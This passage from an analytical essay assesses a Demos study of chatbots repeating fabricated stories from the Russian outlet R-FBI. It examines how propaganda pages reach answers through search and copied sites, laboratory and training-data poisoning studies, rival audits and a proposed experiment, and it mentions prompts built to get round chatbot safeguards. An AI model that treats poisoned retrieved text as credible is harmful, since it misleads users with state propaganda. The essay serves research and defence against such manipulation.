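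These problems would affect comparisons between the models less. All five faced the same claims, so an unusually difficult set would have raised all their figures, and much of that effect would cancel out in a comparison. This is another reason to want the figures for each model.

Even the lowest figure in the table, 9.2%, would mean that the models served the outlet's purpose in about one answer in eleven, which is worrying when the subject is human meat being sold in shops. The test is good evidence that these models could do this repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that the rate is one in six rather than, say, one in eight or one in five.

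### Objections to the choice of models

Miller calls the five models "frontier" models, a term that usually refers to the most capable ones available. The term describes at least three of them poorly, because GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 are smaller models that their makers offer for speed and low cost. All three came out in 2025. The summary of the Demos report that The Living Library reprints instead uses "leading AI services", which describes the companies better than the particular models.

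OpenAI objected that the study used a model that the company had since retired and that was available only through its API, not in ChatGPT. An API lets a developer's software send text to a model and receive the reply. ChatGPT is a finished product for which OpenAI has already chosen the model, the search tool and the instructions. The model, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only through the API in 2026, when Demos probably ran the test. But in May 2025 OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT, where free users received it once they reached their limit on the main model.

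Mistral made a similar distinction between the "raw" models in the study and Vibe Work, its ready-made agent. The company told Nilsson-Julien that the raw models let users choose their own prompts and settings, while Vibe Work has built-in reasoning and scans the context. In the remarks she reports, Mistral did not claim that Vibe Work would have rejected the mining story. According to InternetUA, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content. Demos apparently did not test ChatGPT either.

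The companies are right that the results cannot be applied directly to their chatbots, but it is less clear how much difference the finished product makes. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. That is encouraging for the companies, but the AI summaries that appear above search results, which are also finished products, did worse in the same test. People see these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot. The claims also differed from Demos's, so the chatbots' better performance may have had little to do with their being finished products.

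It also makes sense to test models through an API, because developers build customer-service assistants, study aids and many other apps on them, and the people who use those apps may not know which model is answering. Small, cheap models appeal to developers, who pay for every question. InternetUA reports that Miller sees a particular danger in companion apps because users spend a long time talking to a virtual partner. Such an app may run on a rented or downloaded model without the protections that OpenAI or Mistral add to their own products. OpenAI's objection would have been much weaker if Demos had presented its study as a test of what developers can buy, but Miller introduces the subject with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the names the public knows.

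Nilsson-Julien reports the companies' objections without a reply from Demos. Miller's page, published six weeks after the report, does not address them either and still describes the models as "frontier". Separate figures for each model would address part of OpenAI's complaint. If GPT-4.1 Mini had served the outlet's purpose in a third of its answers, excluding it would lower the overall figure to about 12%. If it had done so in a sixth of them, excluding it would not change the figure.

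The age of the models is a separate problem. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 Mini, the small model of its next generation, in August 2025, almost a year before Demos published. Google had also released a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, which the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that works on the use of data, was using early in 2026 to test answers about government services. Grok 4.20 was more recent than the other three named models. Nobody can tell how old the tested Claude model was without knowing its version, though the Open Data Institute used Claude 4.5 Haiku in its test, and GDI was testing Claude Sonnet 5 by October 2026.

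Studies of AI systems often have this problem, because companies release models faster than researchers can collect answers, classify them and write a report. The Open Data Institute's test also included GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1 Mini. Newer models might not have done much better. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers, although GDI had deliberately chosen subjects with little mainstream coverage.

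OpenAI has retired GPT-4.1 Mini, so that part of the study also can't be repeated through its API. Anyone can still download Mistral Small 3.2 and ask it about crypto farms, but a search would now return different pages, including news reports about the Demos study.

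## How the outlet's pages reach a chatbot's answer

By 26 January 2026 the crypto-mining story had appeared as an R-FBI investigation, an article under Leiroz's byline and a copy on a message board. Before a chatbot could cite any of these, a search engine had to find the page and rank it high enough, a search tool had to pass part of it to the model, and the model had to treat that text as credible. Web hosts, search companies and AI developers can all interrupt this process, but each can easily miss a story like this one.

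### From publication to citation

A hosting company could take R-FBI's site offline, or a registrar could suspend its web address, but a publisher can move to a host in a country that does not apply the sanctions. Chatbots were still citing R-FBI's articles when Demos ran its test. Closing the site would also leave copies of the articles elsewhere. VT Foreign Policy's editors may not check a story about Ukrainian power stations before publishing it, and a message board's moderators may never have heard of R-FBI.

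Search engines discover pages with crawlers, programs that visit websites, follow the links and store the text in an index. A site owner can guide crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which states which parts of the site they may visit, and a sitemap, which lists the addresses of its pages. DFRLab attributes the Pravda network's heavy presence in Common Crawl partly to how the network set up these two files. A site owner can use robots.txt to turn away crawlers that obey it, but the file does not stop them from collecting propaganda that the owner wants collected.

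The search company therefore has to decide whether to index the site. This is awkward for Google because its AI features have no separate index. According to PinMeTo's *Google details how to control content in AI search*, a page can appear in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, only if it is in the ordinary index and Google is allowed to show an extract from it. If Google dropped R-FBI from that index, journalists could no longer find the outlet's stories there either. Google could instead filter the results just before they reach its AI features, but it would need to know which sites to filter.

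Search engines also try to group pages with nearly identical text and show only one of them. That works well for word-for-word copies but less well for translations or rewritten stories.

The search engine then ranks the pages it finds. A question about crypto farms at the Kryvyi Rih thermal power station falls into a data void, like the one around the Cyprus hotel in Lawfare's example, so few other pages compete with R-FBI's. The search engine may rank R-FBI low because few respected sites link to it, but if the search returns only three results, R-FBI's page is third at worst, and a chatbot may well read all three.

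An exclusion list would keep R-FBI out whatever its rank. GDI suggests a "dynamic" list of sites attributed to hostile states. R-FBI would clearly belong on it, but VT Foreign Policy, which publishes many contributors, might not. Blocking a whole message board because of one post would be excessive. A list can also be too slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, probably made with AI, that appeared on 20 October 2026 and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, when the article came out, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's claims.

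After the search tool chooses pages, the developer can attach a warning to extracts from any known propaganda outlets the system recognises. The model may also reject the story on its own. Huo reports that in the test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading falsehoods uncritically. A search engine mostly lists pages, so the models had probably discarded some of the false material their searches found. Models do not do this reliably, since a model also writes the AI summaries that did worse in the same test.

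Finally, the reader can follow the link. If it leads to R-FBI's own site, the reader at least has a name to look up. If it leads to VT Foreign Policy, the reader must notice that the article credits R-FBI and then find out what R-FBI is. Fact-checkers may not catch the problem either. Miller points out that they usually check the claims in an answer, not the sources the system retrieved. They might correct the claim about crypto mining, but the chatbot could still retrieve the page behind it for the next question.

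### One source on many sites

The models in the Demos test cited R-FBI's material through 437 unique links. Miller writes that these links led to a set of sites that reinforce one another, and that the report calls this technique of making one source look like many "synthetic laundering".

Suppose eight sites copy the crypto-mining story and a chatbot's search returns all eight. Some credit "human rights investigators", others mention "insiders at Energoatom", and a few give no source. All eight versions depend on the same anonymous testimony, but the model receives a separate extract from each site. It may write that several outlets have reported the story and list the links as proof.

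Counting copies of one report as separate reports can make an unlikely story seem probable. A reader who thinks a story has a 1% chance of being true gives it odds of 1 to 99. If the reader believes that each report from a separate newsroom doubles the odds, eight such reports would multiply them by 2⁸, or 256, giving odds of 256 to 99 and a probability of 72%. Eight copies of a single report should double the odds only once, which gives a probability of about 2%. A chatbot does not do this calculation when it writes an answer, but a reader who sees eight links may reason in roughly this way.

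The figure of 437 links is good evidence that the models found R-FBI's material in many places. Demos took its claims from ten articles, and R-FBI publishes in four languages, so those articles would make up at most about 40 pages on the outlet's own site. The remaining links, nearly 400, must have led to copies elsewhere or to other articles, though some could be variants of the same address, since websites often add a tracking code to the end of a link.

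Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien gives the number of sites, which would be more informative than the number of links. Four hundred pages on three websites would be a much weaker disguise than 400 pages on 100 websites. It is also unclear how often each link appeared. The models might have cited one page in hundreds of answers and most of the others only once.

Copying is also normal in journalism. When the Associated Press reports an earthquake, hundreds of newspapers print the same text, and a chatbot could also count those copies as independent confirmations. But newspapers usually credit the agency, which has a reputation for accuracy to protect. Leiroz also credits his source, R-FBI, but it has no reputation for accuracy.

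R-FBI's associates probably did not start this copying to influence chatbots. Leiroz was already posting on VT Foreign Policy in September 2023, when chatbots that searched the web were still fairly new. An article on an American-looking site is easier to share with American readers than one on a Russian foundation's site. The copies may now influence chatbots too, but that could be a side effect of a method that already worked on people.

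### The page audit and "max-snippet:-1"

Demos also examined how the operation built its pages. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. He adds that the writing contained many statistics, few hedges and invented chains of attribution, which models wrongly treat as signs of authority. A member of the Demos team, apparently Perry, told Nilsson-Julien that the Russians had surrounded the documents with "hundreds of little technical details" that made them visible when they should not have been.

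The 98% probably refers to a page setting called "max-snippet:-1". Miller does not name it, but flyingpenguin says the report treats this setting as a strong signal of deliberate targeting. The setting is an instruction in a page's code that visitors do not normally see. Google introduced it to let website owners limit the snippet, the few lines of text below a link in search results. As Search Engine Land's *Google's new snippet settings give webmasters control over their search listings display* explains, the owner enters a maximum length in characters. A value of 50 would allow a short phrase, and −1 means no limit.

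In March 2025 Google changed its documentation to state that "nosnippet", an instruction related to max-snippet, also covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, according to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025). A page with that instruction cannot serve as direct input for either. PinMeTo lists max-snippet among the controls for restricting what Google shows. A low limit might therefore give Google's AI less text to use, and an owner who chose −1 has decided not to set one.

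The setting still does much less than "unlimited text extraction" suggests. A crawler finds it only after reading the page, and a value of −1 does not unlock any text that was previously closed. If the owner leaves the setting out, Google normally chooses the snippet length itself, so the practical difference is small. The setting is also meant for search engines. Google was the only company in the Demos test that runs a major one, although the other companies' models may have used results from Google or Microsoft's Bing.

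Flyingpenguin's main objection is that a standard plugin for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, adds the setting automatically. Yoast, which makes the plugin, confirms in its technical specification that the plugin puts "max-snippet:-1" on each public page by default, along with similar settings for images and videos.

Yoast was responding to a French law, not to chatbots. The law, based on new European copyright rules, meant that publishers could lose their snippets on Google unless they opted in. In *Robots meta changes for Google*, Yoast explained that other European countries might soon follow, so it would opt in all its users, except for pages whose owners had blocked indexing or snippets. Business Creator Plus' *Yoast SEO users will be opted into all of its snippet features*, a repost of a news article about the change, dates from September 2019, more than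 three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rank Math, a competing plugin, behaves similarly. On the support page *remove meta robots tag*, the company tells a user who wants to remove the setting to untick a box.

Some of the organisations that study Russian propaganda also have it on their pages. It is in the code of ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of AI answers about elections, and of an article on the website of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank. That article, *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026), warns about Russia's use of AI. On both pages, the values for text, images and videos match Yoast's defaults.

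Flyingpenguin also found the setting on Demos's release page for the report and on the Euronews article about it. The blogger is the only source for the Demos page, but the claim about Euronews is plausible because the German version of the article, Euronews' *Forscher warnen* (2026), has the setting. The German page's limit on video previews differs from Yoast's default, so Euronews may have chosen these values itself. Even a deliberate choice of −1 can therefore have an ordinary purpose, such as attracting readers from Google. The Council on Foreign Relations page about the Talarico video lacks the setting and specifies only the size of image previews.

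The strength of the 98% figure as evidence of intent depends on how common the setting is elsewhere. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody designed a page for AI systems, and that 98% of such pages would have the setting. If 95% of ordinary pages also had it, finding it would raise the probability only to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.95), or 50.8%. If 10% of ordinary pages had it, the probability would rise to 91%. These figures for ordinary pages are invented, and neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien mentions that Demos checked a comparison group. Given what the plugins do, the true share among WordPress sites is likely to be high, so the setting is almost no evidence of intent.

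The writing itself may offer more evidence. The crypto-mining article fits Miller's description, with its many figures and anonymous insiders. Anyone reading Leiroz's version depends on Leiroz to relay what R-FBI wrote, and on R-FBI to relay what the insiders said. If R-FBI invented the insiders, it was clearly trying to deceive somebody.

However, the precise figures and inside sources could be meant for human readers, since they make a story more convincing to people too. A tabloid selling a false scandal would use them without thinking about AI, and propagandists relied on invented witnesses long before chatbots existed. Demos could have tested its explanation by comparing R-FBI's recent articles with those from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. A sharp rise in the number of statistics per page after chatbots began to search the web would have suggested a change of audience. A comparison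 with other conspiracy sites would also have helped.

Features that only software can detect would be better evidence than the writing style if ordinary sites rarely have them. Perry's "hundreds of little technical details" may include some, but Nilsson-Julien does not describe any. The full audit quite possibly has stronger evidence than the 98%, but the part that has attracted most attention cannot distinguish R-FBI from a think tank that studies it.

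### What laboratory tests have found

R-FBI's pages could influence chatbots because of how retrieval works, whatever the outlet intended. Researchers study this by planting false passages in a collection of documents, connecting the collection to a model and asking it questions. The blogger dadaam, in *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, cites an early study that planted five texts in a collection of 2,681,468 and succeeded 97% of the time, though the researchers had designed the texts to succeed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noted that earlier work had explored many such attacks without thoroughly assessing the practical threat.

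*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, June 2026) is more useful for understanding R-FBI because it varied the system around the false passages. The study took 100 pairs of similar questions from two standard collections: HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, and MS MARCO, whose questions are about passages from the web. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer and had a language model write a passage supporting it in the neutral tone of an encyclopedia.

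They then tested all 432 combinations of two question collections, three search methods, three numbers of retrieved passages, three arrangements of the databases, two passage lengths, two amounts of overlap between passages, and two models. For each combination, they recorded whether the search found a planted passage and whether the model gave the wrong answer, gave the right one or declined to answer. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each change while the others stayed the same. The table shows the five largest effects on how often the model gave the planted answer.

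| Change to the system | Effect on the share of planted answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 |
| Searching through links between related documents instead of by matching words | −14.3 |
| Searching by similarity of meaning instead of by matching words | −7.3 |
| Planting false passages in both databases instead of one | +6.2 |
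| Adding a second database without false passages | −4.4 |

The choice of model mattered most. Gpt-oss-120b declined to answer 8 percentage points less often than Llama 4 Scout, and accepted the planted claim more often. A model that rarely declines to answer may seem more helpful in everyday use, but it is a worse choice when the search has found only propaganda.

The search method had a large effect partly because of how the researchers wrote the passages. Each one began with a sentence containing both the question and the false answer. A search that counts matching words, with extra weight for rare ones, will rank such a passage high. The other two methods retrieved the planted passages less often. The difference was larger on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, where all three methods found planted passages in most cases.

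When the search returned five passages instead of two, the chance that at least one was false rose by 9.2 percentage points, as expected, since a longer list is more likely to include a false passage. The length of the passages and the overlap between them made little difference.

The database results are the closest equivalent to synthetic laundering. When both databases were contaminated instead of one of the two, the share of planted answers rose by 6.2 points, so repetition helped the false claim. But the second database also contained another copy of the genuine documents. The share was only 1.8 points (6.2 − 4.4) higher with two contaminated databases than with a single contaminated database on its own. Doubling both the true and the false material therefore changed little, which suggests that the balance between them matters more than the number of copies.

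Pereira and colleagues did not test most of the features in Demos's audit. All their planted passages had the same neutral tone, so the results cannot show whether a model is more likely to believe a text with many statistics or few hedges. The experiment therefore neither supports nor contradicts Miller's view that models mistake these features for authority.

An attack is also easier in the laboratory than on the open web. The researchers put their passages straight into the databases, whereas R-FBI has to get its pages indexed and ranked among billions of others. The search methods in the laboratory study ignored a site's reputation, which commercial search engines consider. The researchers also wrote each passage for a question they already knew, while R-FBI cannot know what people will ask. Demos created a similar match, however, by basing its questions on R-FBI's articles.

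Some evidence suggests that these obstacles are not enough. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at Lasso Security influenced AI answers by manipulating publicly available web content. Lasso sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its demonstration also provides little information about how often such attempts fail.

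The open web may be more dangerous than the laboratory in one respect. The study's questions had known answers, and its databases contained genuine documents that could compete with the planted ones. A web search for a story as strange as the one about human meat may find many copies of it and no competing pages.

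## Deliberate manipulation, training data or thin coverage

The Demos researchers believe that the models repeated R-FBI's stories because somebody had shaped the outlet's pages for AI systems to find and trust. But a model might also repeat a story because the story was in its training data, or because its search found little else. Each explanation predicts different behavior when researchers change the test conditions.

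The simplest change is to switch off web search. If a model still says that Ukrainian officials run crypto farms at power stations, R-FBI's pages on the live web cannot be the cause. That would point to training. However, models tend to go along with their users, so a model with no information about the farms may still supply a figure when someone asks how much electricity they use.

Researchers could also test the effect of new coverage, such as a detailed refutation of the crypto-mining story by a major news agency. If thin coverage was the problem, models should now find the refutation and reject the story. If R-FBI's pages were influential because of how somebody built them, they should still lead some answers to accept the claim despite the refutation. A model that had learned the story in training would probably also give better answers, since it could draw on the refutation.

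Finally, researchers could block R-FBI's site and all known copies of its stories. This would do nothing about a claim learned in training.

| Explanation | Search switched off | Reliable coverage easy to find | R-FBI's pages and all copies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody shaped the pages for retrieval | Claim disappears | Claim survives in some answers | Claim disappears |
| The model learned the claim in training | Claim remains, without genuine links | Claim becomes rarer but may survive | Claim remains |
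| The search found little else | Claim disappears | Claim nearly disappears | Claim disappears |

Thin coverage and pages shaped to influence chatbots lead to the same result in two of the three tests, so only a change in coverage can distinguish between them.

More than one explanation can apply to the same answer. An invented event creates its own data void, so R-FBI's page might have come first anyway, but its staff may also have built the page to attract AI systems. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to Storm-1516's stories spreading widely, without any plan to reach chatbots, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems, such as the Pravda network's.

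### What models pick up in training

DFRLab looked for memorised propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that continues whatever text it receives. The researchers typed the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model produced the rest almost word for word, without a web search. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

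The method failed with Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many copies of a single text may leave a stronger trace than many different texts, or Meta may have filtered the site out. The test could not settle the question for the Pravda network because the Llama model's training data ended in December 2023. Common Crawl held only 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Researchers could use the same method on R-FBI's articles from 2021 to 2023.

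Research on China offers better evidence that training on state media changes a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained a copy of an older Llama model on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. With as few as 6,400 added documents, the copy gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese. The comparison with the original model makes the added documents the likely cause. Commercial models had also memorised some of this material. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated that part of the work with newer models and reported on his site, solomonmg, that they had memorised far more.

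This shows that propaganda in training data can shift a model's general attitude. It is less clear that a small outlet can teach a model a particular story about meat factories. A developer's filter may also stop such material from reaching the model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes a filter that excludes the Pravda network and other web domains under EU sanctions.

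Dates rule out training data as the source in some cases, including the false video about James Talarico and the R-FBI article that Mistral's answer on crypto mining resembled. However, Nilsson-Julien says pro-Kremlin sources have made the mining allegation repeatedly, so Mistral's training data may have included an earlier version that made the new one seem more plausible.

### NewsGuard's audit and the reply to it

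Researchers began arguing over these explanations in March 2025, a year before the Demos study, when NewsGuard published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, using an innocent, a leading and a malign prompt for each claim. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

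NewsGuard had good reason to suspect that the network was not writing for people. The network published about 3.6 million articles a year, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

The audit was weaker evidence that the network had succeeded. Its percentages imply that 151 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 of the 450 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which may explain part of the gap. But the network only republishes other sources' material, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in Russian state media. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the data chatbots retrieve,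 while the full report also says it saturates training data. The audit did not test the two routes separately.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in October with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They had run their own test on 22 April, using the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They entered each of 13 English prompts into every chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories.

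Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini did so in 13.5% of its answers in each city, accounting for 14 of the 21. Demos later tested the same Gemini model through a different route. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim.

The researchers based their case for data voids mainly on which prompts produced those links. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the prompts about obscure Pravda stories, and none from those about the three well-known claims. If the network had successfully groomed the models, they argued, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of prompts. They also thought hallucination was an unlikely explanation, because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none produced a fake web address.

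This is reasonable evidence that thin coverage matters, though it comes from only 13 prompts. It is weaker evidence about the role of training data, because the researchers counted links, and a model can repeat what it learned in training without linking to a source. However, in one NewsGuard example, ten chatbots were asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a Storm-1516 story that NewsGuard describes as widely debunked. Four answered yes and cited Pravda articles. If debunkings were easy to find at the time, thin coverage cannot fully explain those answers.

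Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for designing some to get around the chatbots' safeguards. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot failed if it merely agreed with the falsehood in the question. A third of the prompts were malign, so they alone would have produced a rate of 33.3% if all of them had succeeded. But the Azov question was neutral, so the malign prompts were not the only problem.

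Another criticism was that NewsGuard had mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. This seems only partly fair. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that called a claim misinformation counted as a debunk, but one that repeated the claim and only advised caution counted as a failure.

Alyukov and colleagues, by contrast, may have been too lenient, because they counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the claim. About ten of the answers with Pravda links said there were "conflicting reports", which resembles the false debate that Demos included in its 16.6%. Counting these answers as failures would raise the rate from 5% to about 7.5%, and similar answers without Pravda links might raise it further.

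The timing may also have helped the chatbots in the later test, because publishing an audit can partly fill the data void it investigates. NewsGuard published its findings on 6 March, nearly seven weeks before Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, and its article explained why several of the claims were false. A chatbot that searched for Zelenskyy's supposed ban on Truth Social in late April could find that explanation. The same applies to an informal check that Alena Radina described for UTS in November 2025, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. In a later round of NewsGuard's tests, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, including non-responses, compared with 52% in March, though the claims may not have been the same.

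The two sides were closer on data voids than the dispute suggests. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, argued that misinformation sites are often the only news sources the models can reach. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether anyone had deliberately exploited this. Alyukov and colleagues doubted that the Pravda network had. They reasoned that an operation trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, but the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

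R-FBI does concentrate on obscure subjects. It invents its own events, so the argument that deliberate exploitation is unlikely in Pravda's case does not apply to it. But its stories would have been just as obscure if it wrote only for human readers.

### The Global Disinformation Index study

In October 2026 GDI published a test that focused on data voids from the start. The researchers looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and that mainstream media had covered barely or not at all. They then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about these topics. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and GDI found that Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

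These percentages include answers that many people would consider acceptable. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it had not, but Russia's Ministry of Defence had announced that it had. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and Russian state media, and said it had found no independent confirmation. Claude's answer counted as repetition, as did one from Mistral that simply stated that Russia had taken the village.

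GDI therefore sorted the answers further. "Clean" answers did not repeat the claim. The rest flagged it with a specific warning, attributed it without judging it, or presented it as true. GDI reports these three categories as shares of the answers that repeated a claim. The table converts them into approximate shares of all 128 answers, assuming that the categories do not overlap.

| How the model handled the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
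|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Mistral was much more likely than Claude to mislead a reader, although their headline figures are almost identical. Claude most often reported the claim with a warning, which is probably the most useful response a chatbot can give when a ministry has announced something that nobody else has confirmed.

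The 128 answers may cover only 16 questions. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, receiving answers in all four categories, and may have repeated every question as often. The study also focused on data voids and had no comparable set of well-covered false claims, so it cannot show how much of the 70% was due to thin coverage.

GDI then tested an exclusion list of 191 sites with Claude. The list reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. Sites missing from the list may have carried the same claims. Training data is a less likely reason for agreement with the Volnoye claim because it was so recent. Russian state media reported it in July 2026, and GDI was asking about it by August.

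The sample was too small to show that the list had no effect on agreement. If the 34 pairs of answers were independent, the difference of 9 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. But the result does show that removing known propaganda sites from a search is much easier than removing their claims.

NewsGuard reported a better result with its own filters. In *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said that two sets of NewsGuard data had "completely eliminated" false claims from a group of Russian operations. Ten leading chatbots given the same prompts produced disinformation in one in five answers. NewsGuard sells this kind of data, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Testing the same models with and without the filters would also have been more convincing, because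 the ten chatbots may have differed from the filtered models in other ways.

### What the Demos test can separate

The links and dates in the Demos answers are fairly strong evidence that the chatbots used retrieval. This weakens flyingpenguin's suggestion that the models merely reproduced the stories from their training data, though training data may also have contributed.

Demos could learn more about this from the answers it already has by dividing the 50 claims into those R-FBI published before each model's training data ended and those it published later. If the models accepted new claims as often as old ones, training on R-FBI's articles probably would not matter much. The comparison would have to account for the extra time older stories have had to attract fact-checks.

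The published design is much less able to distinguish deliberate manipulation from thin coverage. All 50 claims came from R-FBI, and Miller told Nilsson-Julien that they did not belong in "any sort of mainstream discourse". Testing equally false but widely debunked claims would have shown whether the models still relied on propaganda when debunkings were available.

The page audit cannot make up for this, because nearly all the audited pages had the same text-extraction setting. Demos could instead compare the number of statistics, or the other technical details, on pages that models cited and on similar R-FBI pages they never cited. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien mentions such a comparison, or any test with search switched off or R-FBI's sites blocked.

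Flyingpenguin also finds the 16.6% figure itself suspicious, because NewsGuard reported exactly the same rate for false claims about Australia's election in May 2025, and suggests that the design of such tests may be at fault. But NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with its three styles of prompt, and *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election*, on Senator Paterson's website, reports that the chatbots did worst on the malign prompts. Demos tested five models on different claims in three languages and classified the answers differently. A shared flaw might push both rates up, but it would not explain why they match to the first decimal place. NewsGuard's three prompt styles had also produced a rate of 33.55% for the Pravda claims, so they do not generally lead to 16.6%.

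Coincidences like this are not very rare. There are about 280 possible values between 5% and 33% at one decimal place, so if all were equally likely, two particular tests would match about once in 280 times. But NewsGuard publishes audits every month, and comparing Demos's figure with 20 of them would give about a 7% chance of at least one match.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better test would give the same models the same questions under several conditions. The researchers could keep Demos's 50 claims and save the pages a normal search returns for each question. Every model would then receive the same pages, so changes in search rankings could not affect the result.

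The normal search results would serve as the baseline. In one comparison group, the models would have no search results. In a second, the researchers would remove R-FBI's pages and every copy they could find. A third group would receive the original results plus an accurate article refuting the claim, which the researchers could write themselves if no fact-checker had published one. For the last group, they would replace R-FBI's pages with plain versions that made the same allegations without the statistics, invented attributions and technical details.

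Five models answering each question four times in one language would produce 1,000 answers per condition, or 5,000 in total. Repeating the questions matters because some models are inconsistent. Alyukov and colleagues found that in 17% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported the false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

The researchers should also invent equally strange claims that nobody has published. A model cannot have learned these in training or found them on the web, so any agreement would come from the wording of the question or the model's guesswork. If, with search switched off, models accepted 4% of the unpublished claims and 5% of R-FBI's claims, training would explain little of their agreement with R-FBI.

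Suppose the models accepted R-FBI's claims in 16% of answers at baseline, 4% with the refutation added and 15% with the plain pages. Thin coverage would be the main problem, and the style of R-FBI's pages would hardly matter. If the plain pages instead reduced the rate to 6%, Demos would have good evidence that models treat that style as a sign of authority.

This would still leave open whether the technical details help R-FBI's pages rank high, because the researchers would have fixed the search results in advance. They could test that separately by publishing pairs of pages about harmless invented subjects, such as a village festival, and giving only one page in each pair the features that Demos found. If chatbots cited those pages much more often than the plain ones, that would show the features work on the open web too.

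Mistral Small 3.2 would be a good model to start with because it is still available. Researchers could also train a copy of it on R-FBI's articles, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama and Chinese state media, and measure how many of the outlet's claims the copy accepted with search switched off.

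## How the result compares with other tests of chatbots

Until somebody runs such an experiment, other tests of chatbots are the best check on Demos's result. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers chose to count. The researchers in Manchester and Bern found that 5% of answers supported a false claim, while GDI found that about 70% repeated one. Three more tests fall in between.

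### Counting the sources that chatbots cite

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes ISD's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. ISD asked each chatbot 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, three each on NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Nearly 18% of the 300 answers cited at least one Russian state-attributed source, a category that ranges from official government channels and RT to sites with hidden links to Russian intelligence. Many of these sources are under EU sanctions. Reporters Without Borders had a similar finding a year later, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

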